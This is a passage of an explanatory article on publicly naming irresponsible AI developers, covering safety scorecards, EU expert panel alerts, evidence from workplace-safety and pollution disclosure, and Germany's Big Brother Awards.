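# Publicly Naming Irresponsible AI Developers: Expert Councils, Scorecards and Awards

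## What is public naming of AI developers, and who does it?

In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they build AI. The grades appeared in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

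Public naming means publishing a judgement that an identified company or body has behaved badly, so that others will react to it. A naming body is any panel, group, jury or agency that publishes such judgements. It usually has no power over the company and relies on customers, employees, investors, journalists or lawmakers to act on the verdict. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, for example, argue that competition may reward profit over safety, and that grades anyone can compare counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

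### The forms it takes

An advisory council is a group of outside experts whom a company, government or international organisation appoints to advise it. The council can give general advice without naming anyone. For example, the United Nations has a scientific panel to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Members of a review panel, by contrast, weigh evidence about several companies and grade them.

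A scorecard, or index, is a recurring publication that scores several companies on the same list of criteria, called indicators, such as whether outside testers see a model before release. The AI Safety Index is a scorecard that uses a review panel. Indicators can also measure a company's products instead of its policies. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

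Some documents use a scorecard format to grade a single company. The *OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI a year after its deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its restructuring. The criteria come from that deal and from the law, which makes it harder for OpenAI to object to the choice of standard, though it can still dispute how the standard is interpreted. The deal required one more director who would sit only on the board of the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI added one. The *Report Card* judged that this met the minimum but missed the intent, since nine of the parent's eleven directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company they oversee.

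A shaming award is a mock prize for bad practice, like the Big Brother Awards given by privacy campaigners, while a recognition prize sincerely rewards good practice. In AI, recognition prizes tend to go to people and small projects. Pioneers Post's *Award-winning women recognised for their leadership in shaping responsible AI* (2026) covers a programme that picked ten women from 250 applications. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose its own judges for a contest among builders and entrepreneurs, according to Irish Tech News' *Announcing Mozilla's 'Responsible AI Challenge' top prize winners*. Partnership on AI's *Partnering for Impact* honours one of the organisation's own founders, among others. These prizes don't put much pressure on large developers, because a company that wins nothing hasn't been publicly judged.

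| Form | Who appoints the judges? | Does it name companies? | Does anything follow automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | The company, government or organisation that wants the advice | Seldom | No |
| Review panel | The organisation that publishes the grades | Yes, every company under review | No |
| Scorecard or index | The publisher, which may use a panel or its own staff | Yes, good and bad alike | No |
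| Shaming award | The organisers, usually campaigners | Yes, the "winners" | No |
| Recognition prize | The sponsor or organiser | Winners only, often people and not companies | Only the prize itself |

A company with an F can go on selling the same model the next morning.

Much naming happens outside these forms. In the last days of 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began using its new image-editing feature to make sexualised pictures of real people. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) reports that Grok produced roughly 4.4 million images in nine days, nearly half of them containing sexualised imagery of women. Officials quickly joined the campaigners. Eight US senators wrote to X and other AI companies on 13 January 2026, and ten days later 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, urging it to do more about the harm. National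 Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) describes both letters. An attorney general's letter is more threatening than a campaigner's article because an attorney general can go to court, although the letter itself doesn't legally require the company to act.

### Why anyone relies on reputation

Public naming focuses mostly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful of companies do this, nearly all in the United States and China, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Many of these companies' safety promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required when the company made them. Many of the promises appear in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for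 and what it will do if it finds them.

Companies can easily take back promises like these. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause unilaterally if certain danger thresholds came near. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped the pledge, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. No law had required the pledge, so the main consequence of abandoning it was probably embarrassment from outside criticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

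Five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and the EU approached, so the frameworks are becoming less voluntary. But some of the thresholds still have no numbers. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

That last problem arises partly because outsiders know little about what happens inside these companies. Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* quotes a description of large language models as "inscrutable stochastic systems developed in closed environments", often by corporations that will not share information about their design. This secrecy makes it hard to trace who is responsible when an output does harm. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend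 on systems they cannot inspect or audit.

A published grade can lead companies to disclose some information, because disclosure itself earns marks. Ten of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index concern information sharing. But secrecy makes the grade less informative. The reviewers worked largely from public material and a survey, which four of the nine companies did not answer, Axios reported. A low grade can therefore reflect bad practice or just a lack of disclosure, and readers can't tell which from the headline grade.

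Legal enforcement has also been slow. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, more than two years after the Act was adopted, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Enforcement has since sped up. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

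The EU's rules also cover only the EU. The United Nations panel counted dozens of governance instruments across jurisdictions and called them fragmented, with few that measure whether they work. Regulatory differences affect scorecards too. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to anything the companies had done independently. Still, scorecard publishers can ask companies in Hangzhou and San Francisco the same questions without waiting for a treaty.

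A naming body can also act on weaker evidence than a court would accept. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may not get it until it is too late. A naming body can publish based on what it knows now, though this makes it more likely to be wrong about someone it names.

AI companies have sometimes changed course without a law requiring it. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a survey of who can influence a company's conduct from inside and outside, describes how Google pulled out of Project Maven, a US military programme to classify drone video, in 2018 after press coverage and staff protests. In 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped providing facial recognition to police under pressure from nonprofits, the public, governments and their own management. Many groups applied pressure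 at once in both cases, so it is hard to say how much a published verdict alone would have done.

### Does any international body both advise and name?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no single standing international body that advises governments and developers on AI and also states publicly which developers have behaved badly. Several bodies do part of this work, and a couple come close enough that they might count under a looser reading of that description.

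The bodies with the most scientific authority only advise. The United Nations states that its scientific panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in synthesizing the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The mission of the Global Council for Responsible AI, according to the University of Bath's *Global Ambassador for the United Kingdom*, is to give everyone a platform for discussing and shaping AI policy, which is different from judging developers.

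UN human rights experts write to companies by name. The UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *X Corp* is a shortened version of a letter sent on 30 December 2025 to the company behind the platform X. The letter was confidential for 48 hours before it became public, and X Corp did not reply. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, replied to a different rapporteur. Palantir's *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025) called her letter "bewilderingly shapeshifting" and its allegations unsubstantiated. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has also urged states and businesses to buy and deploy AI in line with human rights principles, according to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*. But these experts hold separate human rights mandates, and the questions in the letter to X Corp were about content moderation,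 including automated moderation, not how anyone builds or tests a model.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a better claim to both advising companies and judging them. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes a framework for companies that develop or use AI, which the OECD released at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026. According to the OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026), individuals or organisations from any country can also bring a case about a company's conduct to a National Contact Point, an office that each participating government runs. These offices mainly try to mediate, though they also issue recommendations and determinations. A national office therefore does the judging, and it handles cases from every industry but acts only when someone complains.

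The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents that names developers. The OECD's *Legal and Regulatory Actions Against xAI's Grok for Generating Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) classes the Grok affair as an incident in which an AI system caused direct harm. But the page labels both its summary and the reasoning behind the classification as AI-generated, and it warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. No panel of experts signed a judgement on xAI, so it seems fairer to treat the monitor as a catalogue of news than as a source of expert verdicts.

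The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its members advise the AI Office and national authorities, and they can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind the second ground if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Every alert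 identifies a company, because it must give a point of contact at the model's provider.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must vote for the alert, which is then sent to the AI Office over a secure channel. Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must decide whether to use its powers or close the file. The Commission "may" demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes, but it does not have to. The experts can also ask for a company's internal documents if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office can refuse to pass the request on, but a request from the Commission is much harder to ignore than a nonprofit's survey.

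The panel is regional, with at least four-fifths of its seats reserved for nationals of the EU and its close partners. Its alerts go to a regulator. The European Commission requires the panel's secretariat to publish the members' names, declarations of interest, opinions and recommendations, except for anything confidential. This requirement does not cover alerts, so the panel could vote to flag a company's model without the public hearing of it.

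## How does publicity change what a company does, and what did it change in other industries?

Publicity changes a company's conduct through the people who hear about it. Customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, staff can quit or demand changes, and regulators can investigate. Rival firms can also fix the same fault before anyone names them. Most of the good research on this comes from older industries, where researchers can count injuries, pounds of toxic waste or cases of food poisoning.

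### What a company has to lose

An invented example shows why the same publicity might fail in one case and work in another. Suppose that fixing a safety fault would cost a company $5 million. A campaign group names the company, and its managers think this creates a 10% chance of losing $30 million in contracts. The expected loss is $3 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so the company does nothing. Now suppose that a regulator reads the same report and starts asking questions, which makes customers nervous and raises the chance of losing the contracts to 25%. The expected loss is now $7.5 million, so the company pays for the fix. The fix becomes worthwhile once the chance of losing the contracts exceeds one in six, since a sixth of $30 million is $5 million.

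This assumes that the fix removes the whole risk, which may not be true for a company that is already in the newspapers. If customers never hear about the fix, or don't trust it, it might remove only half the risk. The fix would then save $3.75 million on average but cost $5 million, so the company would do nothing even with the regulator involved.

A rival with the same fault could remove its whole risk by fixing the fault, but it may never be named. If being named would cost it $7.5 million on average, its managers would expect the fix to save money only if they put the chance of being named above two in three. So publicity could change the named company but not its rivals, or the reverse. Economists call the effect on the named company specific deterrence and the effect on everyone else general deterrence.

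Companies may also dislike uncertainty for its own sake. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, express this with a formula for the risk-adjusted value of a decision:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the average outcome, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the outcomes vary), and λ is how much the decision-maker dislikes that variation. In the invented example, a 10% chance of losing $30 million has an average of −$3 million and a standard deviation of $9 million. In millions of dollars, doing nothing is therefore worth −3 − 9λ, while the fix, whose cost is certain, is worth −5. The company fixes the fault if λ is above about 0.22, even without the regulator. Tomei and colleagues argue that λ is low during periods of AI hype. If so, a threat that would worry a cautious company might not worry an AI developer or its investors.

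Even official naming can fail to change what a company does. Packin and Jabotinsky's *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* describes how a regulator's blacklist can damage a firm's reputation and make it harder to get credit, on top of any formal penalty. It also discusses the possibility that a firm will treat these consequences as a normal business expense.

### Customers

Customers can punish a company only if they see the judgement before they buy, understand it quickly and have somewhere else to go. Restaurant hygiene grades nearly meet these conditions. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores then rose, that diners became more sensitive to hygiene when choosing where to eat, and that 20% fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Diners moving to cleaner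 restaurants didn't fully explain the health improvement, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner.

The hospital result became a standard example of disclosure working, but it has held up badly. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined the data, collected more, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the grades were introduced. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. Running the original test on those counties produced the same apparent effect.

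They also argued that the original study set up its statistical comparison wrongly and left out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella. A few outbreaks account for most hospital cases, so a short study period can easily produce a false positive. Better study designs avoid this problem but can't detect even a fairly large effect, so the grades might still have helped.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. A real effect could have spread to neighbouring counties, for example through restaurant chains, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern. The evidence that grades kept people out of hospital therefore seems weak.

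The rise in inspection scores is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect cleaner kitchens or easier grading. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

There is better evidence that diners react to a bad grade when they see it while choosing a restaurant. Researchers worked with the city of San Francisco and Yelp, a website where people look up restaurants, to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. Purchase intentions aren't sales, but the result suggests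 that a grade's effect depends partly on where it appears.

Customers may have some influence even when they can't easily switch suppliers. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003, during which a federal law began requiring suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. The economist Matthew Johnson, whose work on workplace safety appears below, lists it among the studies in which disclosure led to better quality. Few households can choose another water supplier, so the pressure probably came from complaints and embarrassment.

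All these customers were protecting themselves, but customers sometimes also punish a company for harming other people. Johnson cites research showing that BP's fuel margins and sales volumes fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers. But that was one of the most heavily reported industrial disasters in decades, and few scorecards will get that much attention.

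### Investors

To put pressure on a company, investors need information that changes what they expect it to earn, and the ability to sell their holdings or demand a higher return. The best-known test of this is the Toxics Release Inventory, a US register in which companies must report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989.

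Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, compared share prices that day with what he would have expected otherwise, and found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. Resources' *The Green and the Gold* puts the average same-day loss at 0.2 to 0.3 percent, for a sample of over 400 firms. The loss grew with the number of chemicals a firm handled. It was 50 percent larger for firms that might have to pay for cleaning up Superfund sites, badly contaminated places in a federal clean-up programme. The releases in the register were legal, so investors weren't simply reacting to news of lawbreaking.

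*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell the most that day later cut their emissions more than other firms in their industry. This fits the idea that investors forced the change, but it doesn't prove it. The companies that lost the most may also have had the most pollution to cut, or may have expected regulators to come after them.

In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001) thought the register had clearly led companies to pollute less, but that nobody fully understood why. Several studies of oil spills, chemical spills and enforcement actions had found that the fall in a company's share price was about as large as the expected fines and clean-up costs, which left no further loss to attribute to damaged reputation. If that is generally true, investors mostly react to bad publicity because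 they expect somebody with legal power to act on it.

Other results also suggest that share prices are only part of the explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of sites after the EPA added more chemicals to the register, and found that sites owned by private firms, which have no public share price to protect, improved faster. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that investors' reactions varied by industry. A loss of 0.3% is also well within the range of an ordinary day's trading, so it's hard to see why managers would spend much money to avoid it unless they took it as a sign of larger costs to come.

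It is also hard to say how much of the fall in pollution, if any, came from disclosure. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005), a study of petroleum refineries, treats this as an open question and notes that the existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies. Such studies can show that investors noticed the figures, but not what would have happened to emissions without disclosure.

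### What happens to the firms nobody named?

The strongest evidence for public naming comes from workplace safety, and most of it concerns firms that weren't named. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces and fines them for safety violations. One release described a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that lacked standard guardrails and had incurred $73,275 in penalties. The town's newspaper reported the story the same day.

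In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. OSHA didn't announce this rule, so companies couldn't easily aim for a penalty just below the cutoff. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that the first is more likely to be in the newspaper. Johnson could therefore compare what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, isolates cause and effect much better than comparing firms with good and bad reputations.

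Johnson's 2017 draft looks at workplaces in the same sector as the penalised one and within 5 kilometres of it. When the original penalty was below the cutoff, inspectors later found an average of 2.36 violations at these neighbouring workplaces. When it was above the cutoff, they found about 0.45 fewer. But OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each actual press release, a drop of 73%.

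The improvement lasted for the three years that Johnson tracked. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, however close they were. The neighbours also had fewer inspections triggered by a death or several serious injuries, but such inspections are uncommon and that estimate is less certain.

The size of the benefit depends on how many neighbouring workplaces one counts. The 2017 draft, which counted only those within 5 kilometres, calculated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match one press release. The published paper's figure is 210. Johnson's 2022 slides describe improvements out to 50 kilometres, each about 75% as large as the improvement from an inspection, which probably explains most of the difference. The 210 figure does not measure the effect on any single company.

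Inspectors see violations only at the workplaces they visit, so press releases could have affected the results by changing which workplaces were inspected. Johnson checked this by looking only at inspections OSHA had planned in advance, and the results barely changed. He also left out the regions covering New York and New Jersey, where the local offices seem to have ignored the cutoff.

Johnson found it much harder to measure the effect on the workplaces that OSHA named. In a 2014 draft, they seemed to improve, but most of the estimates were statistically insignificant and changed with the range of penalties he included. By 2017 he had a larger sample and some significant results, which he still called only "suggestive". Few named workplaces get a second inspection, and building sites close when the job is done. The first inspection and the large fine may also have already pushed a named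 workplace to improve as much as it was going to. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports more confidently that safety improved at the named site too.

### Were employers afraid of their staff or of the regulator?

Staff need to know what their employer is doing and have enough bargaining power to make it stop. They can quit, organise, or ask for higher pay to put up with the risk, and recruits can turn down the job. Johnson tested how much this power matters by comparing places with strong and weak labour unions. Where unions were common, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces, including those with no union of their own. Where unions were rare, he found no improvement. The results were nearly the same when he compared states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay union dues.

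Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly demands from their workers. He acknowledged that right-to-work states may differ in other ways, since they often have other policies that favour employers. But he found the pattern with two different measures of union strength, which makes it harder to dismiss.

The alternative explanation is that managers read about a neighbour's fine and worried that OSHA would visit them next. A regulator needs evidence of something within its legal powers and enough staff to pursue it, and OSHA had the evidence because it had just done the inspection. Johnson argued against this explanation on the grounds that managers who used the press release as a guide to what inspectors were looking for would have fixed the particular faults it described, but managers fixed other faults at least as much. The named workplaces also seemed to improve more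 than workplaces with similar fines and no publicity, even though they had nothing left to learn about OSHA's fines.

These arguments aren't conclusive. A manager who fears inspectors in general would fix everything, not just the faults in the news. The comparison with unpublicised workplaces relies on results that Johnson called suggestive. Even the union result could partly reflect fear of the regulator, since workers can complain to OSHA and a strong union could make their complaints more credible or more frequent. Complaints led to about a fifth of all inspections.

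This matters for anyone hoping to copy OSHA without its powers, because OSHA's press releases reported official findings and fines. A nonprofit with good evidence might achieve something similar if employers were mainly afraid of their own staff, but much less if they were afraid of OSHA, at least until a regulator picked up the nonprofit's report. Johnson's evidence favours the first explanation, but it includes no cases of naming by a body without legal powers.

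Studies of pollution also suggest that publicity works best where people are organised enough to use it. Cohen describes research showing that toxic releases fell more in US states with more members of environmental groups. Community pressure also tends to be stronger where residents are richer, better educated and more politically active. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that new data in the register changed what households believed about local pollution, although earlier studies had found no effect on how households behaved.

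Local newspapers help too. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) found that among 25,523 plants, those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. According to Johnson's slides, safety improved more in areas with strong local papers.

### Rivals and ratings

Unlike a press release that names one offender, a scorecard ranks many companies. Rivals can respond only if they recognise the comparison as fair and can fix the fault it identifies. Cohen wrote that many environmental managers had told him they closely watched competitors' disclosures to see who was leading and lagging. Companies wanted to look like leaders, or at least to avoid being among the worst.

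Sharkey and Bromley (2015) compared ratings from KLD, an American agency that scored companies for socially responsible investors, with EPA data on the pounds of toxic chemicals each company released. They tracked companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004, along with others that stayed unrated (Chicago Booth, *One Way to Tame Polluters*). Both rated and unrated companies responded to having more rated peers. The Society Pages' *Rating Your Corporate Peers* (2015) likens this to peer pressure among friends. But KLD didn't choose whom to rate at random, and industries with many rated companies may also have faced more pressure from regulators and campaigners for other reasons.

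Grades might affect good and bad performers differently. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected poor ratings to provoke the strongest response, especially from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. They tested this on several hundred firms with environmental ratings, using a sudden expansion in the rating agency's coverage. This design is useful because the newly rated companies hadn't asked for ratings. Johnson includes the study among those showing that rated companies improve.

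Good ratings may lead companies to perform worse afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study that found this effect for some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s. Sharkey and Bromley, by contrast, found that companies responded to being rated, whatever the rating. The two studies cover different decades and measure performance differently, so they could both be right. Still, if a naming body praises the best company in a weak field, there is some risk that the company will relax its efforts.

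A company's disaster can also hurt rivals that nobody has named. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, other oil companies lost market value too. Those that depended more on oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline lost more, and those with little Alaskan oil were barely affected. Investors were apparently asking which other companies faced the same risk, which is roughly what a naming body would want them to do.

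### Do frontier AI developers fit the pattern?

In the more successful cases, someone could measure the fault, the company could fix it cheaply, and people who cared could choose how to respond. These conditions only partly hold for frontier developers.

Some faults in AI companies are easy to establish. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, and an auditor can count how often a facial-analysis product gets faces wrong. The risk of a rare disaster is much harder to measure, because even a reckless developer might go years without one. Information about developers also goes out of date quickly. Cohen complained that the EPA took up to 18 months to release its pollution data, and an AI developer can replace its main model several times in that period.

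Companies may respond to publicity by improving whatever is easiest to count. Cohen imagined a company that releases a tiny amount of a cancer-causing chemical and a huge amount of one that destroys the ozone layer. If a disclosure programme covers only the first, the company may spend its limited budget on reducing that one and put off the more important work. Something like this may have happened with the real register. Doshi and colleagues found that large firms cut their total emissions but didn't significantly cut the particularly harmful ones. An AI developer could similarly earn marks by publishing more documents without making its models any less dangerous.

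The cost of the remedy varies even more. A developer can publish a policy or let in outside testers for relatively little money. Holding back a model while competitors release theirs could cost far more, which may be why developers backed away from their pledges to pause. Some faults have no reliable fix. Nobody yet knows exactly how to make a powerful model trustworthy, whereas OSHA could tell the poultry plant to install guardrails.

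For this reason, Cohen compared disclosure to a tax on pollution. Companies will go beyond what the law requires as long as that costs less than they expect to gain, but nothing guarantees that they will reach any particular level of safety. In the invented example, if the fix cost $50 million instead of $5 million, it would not be worth making even if the company were certain to lose the contracts without it.

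Customers can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes, but they don't see a safety grade when they sign up, and many of the worst risks fall on other people. Business customers have more bargaining power. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have tried to keep their sales up by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal losses. These indemnities protect the customer but do nothing directly for the public. Tomei and colleagues hope that insurers, auditors, purchasing departments and investors will push AI companies towards safer conduct, but they don't claim that market forces would be enough on their own. Their case studies come from commercial property, Zoom, NASA's Apollo programme and the BP oil spill.

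Investors seem to put little pressure on AI developers at present. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to much larger businesses, so even a terrible safety grade has little effect on the share price. If investors respond mostly to expected fines, as Cohen's review suggests, they will care more about safety grades once regulators start imposing large fines.

AI companies' own staff may be the most promising audience for public criticism. Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, they understand the criticisms, and other companies want to hire them. Google's staff showed some of this power when they protested against Project Maven. But AI researchers are rarely in unions, and a worker who fears being crushed by a machine has a more immediate reason to act than a researcher who worries about society in general. Johnson studied factories and building sites, so his results are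 only a rough guide to AI companies.

The fear of being named next probably matters less in AI than it did in workplace safety. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they were responsible for, so a huge number of firms were left to learn from another firm's bad press. The AI Safety Index graded nine developers in July 2026, which leaves few frontier developers ungraded. Most of the index's effect would therefore have to come from the named companies themselves, where Johnson's evidence is weakest.

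## What have shaming awards and recognition prizes achieved in technology?

Technology companies have been winning mock prizes since 1998, when the campaign group Privacy International presented the first Big Brother Awards. EDRi's *Big Brother Awards presented across Europe* counted more than 45 ceremonies in 15 countries by 2003. Only three countries still hold the awards, according to anubis (2026), in *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026*. The German awards have run since 2000, and their organisers publish a list of successes that outsiders can compare with other records.

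### Who runs the German awards, and who judges?

Digitalcourage, a privacy association in Bielefeld called FoeBuD until 2012, organises the German awards. Its income in 2023 was about €1.3 million. Roughly 85% came from membership fees and donations, and no donor gave more than a tenth of the total, according to its *Transparenzbericht* (2025). A company therefore can't easily silence the awards by withdrawing money. But because the awards are annual, the organisers have to pick winners even in years when no one has behaved unusually badly.

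The awards are for companies, institutions and people who invade privacy or misuse personal data "in a prominent and sustained way", according to the organisers' website, BigBrotherAwards. Anyone can nominate a candidate, even anonymously, and the form in BigBrotherAwards' *Nominate* requires only the nominee and the reason. Digitalcourage has also asked hackers for insider knowledge and "incriminating logs".

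A jury of five experts then picks the winners, according to *Fielmann und Apollo Optik erhalten „Überwachungs-Oscar“* (Scheibchen, 2026). The nomination page doesn't explain how the jurors vote or how they compare nominees as different as a church and a telecoms company.

BigBrotherAwards lists five people for 2026: a data protection lawyer, a former state data protection commissioner, a software developer from the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, Digitalcourage's policy director, and a political scientist who appears as a guest speaker. The former commissioner, Thilo Weichert, also co-chairs Digitalcourage, so two of the five hold office in the organisation that gives the awards. The guest speaker, Ralf Bendrath, advises the Greens in the European Parliament and used to advise the lead negotiator of the EU's main data protection law. One of the 2026 awards went to a plan to loosen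 EU data protection rules. The five know the subject very well, but they are campaigners, not neutral judges. The website does publish their affiliations.

### How does the jury argue a verdict?

The jury announces each verdict in a speech, which the organisers publish. One 2020 speech, *Kategorie Digitalisierung* (Simon, Fischer and Wawrzyniak, 2020), was directed at Susanne Eisenmann, then education minister of the state of Baden-Württemberg, who wanted Microsoft to run core services of the state's online platform for schools. The speech first accuses her of handing the data and emails of teachers and pupils to Microsoft and to US intelligence agencies. It then suggests that she was in a hurry because she had halted an earlier platform three days before its trial run in 100 schools and was about to stand for state premier.

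Simon and colleagues then answered the ministry's defences. The ministry said that schools could configure the privacy settings, so the group cited Microsoft's documentation, which describes "essential services" that users can't switch off. When Eisenmann said that keeping the data on a server in the EU would solve the problem, they replied that US law applies to data held by an American company wherever the server is. They ended by listing free software that many of the state's schools already used, and asked Eisenmann to change course. Someone who disagreed with the verdict could check most of it using the speech's 27 notes, which cite sources such as a video of a parliamentary committee, a report by the state's auditors and Microsoft's manuals.

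BigBrotherAwards' *Metro AG*, the 2003 speech against a German retailer, is less careful and mostly fiction. Metro was testing RFID tags, small chips that a nearby device can read by radio, in an experimental supermarket. The speech follows invented characters through the next two years, including a shop assistant who loses pay because a chip in his collar shows that he spends 27 minutes too long in the toilet each day. The jury said that every scenario was either already real or close to what RFID lobbyists were planning, but didn't mark which was which. Because the scenarios were set in the future, Metro could hardly rebut them.

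### Who won in September 2026?

The most recent ceremony took place in Bielefeld on 25 September 2026. BigBrotherAwards (2026) lists these winners:

- Fielmann and Apollo Optik, Germany's two leading high-street opticians, for selling Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which can record people without their noticing
- Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt, for a plan to use the tax number to link citizens' records across government (his second award in two years)
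- The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of laws that the jury expects to erode data protection
- The Protestant Church in northern Germany, for making its parishes use Microsoft services
- Deutsche Telekom, for a planned merger with its American subsidiary T-Mobile US

A community of young people and adults called Teckids also used the ceremony to criticise social media bans for the young.

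None of the winners builds frontier AI, although the Omnibus affects companies that do. As anubis explains, it would let these companies treat AI training as a "legitimate interest" and so use people's data without their consent. Google and TikTok did win in 2025, according to netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* page on the awards.

The first of these awards went to the opticians that sell the glasses, not to Meta. Scheibchen reported that Elisabeth Niekrenz, the lawyer who gave the speech, argued that opticians share the blame because they make the glasses available to ordinary shoppers in every German town. Targeting opticians may also be good tactics, because their customers can easily buy glasses elsewhere, and an optician can stop selling one product more easily than Meta can stop making it.

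Deutsche Telekom's award was the first that the jury has called "preventive". The organisers themselves say that the harm depends on the details of the merger, and the company can fairly object that it hasn't done anything yet. But a plan is usually easier to change than a finished product, so an early award may have a better chance of working.

### Did the awards cause what their organisers claim?

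BigBrotherAwards' *Success Story* describes achievements over two decades. Three involve a specific change that someone else also recorded: a fine for the fashion retailer H&M, the end of the Microsoft plan in Baden-Württemberg, and Metro's attempt to put chips in loyalty cards.

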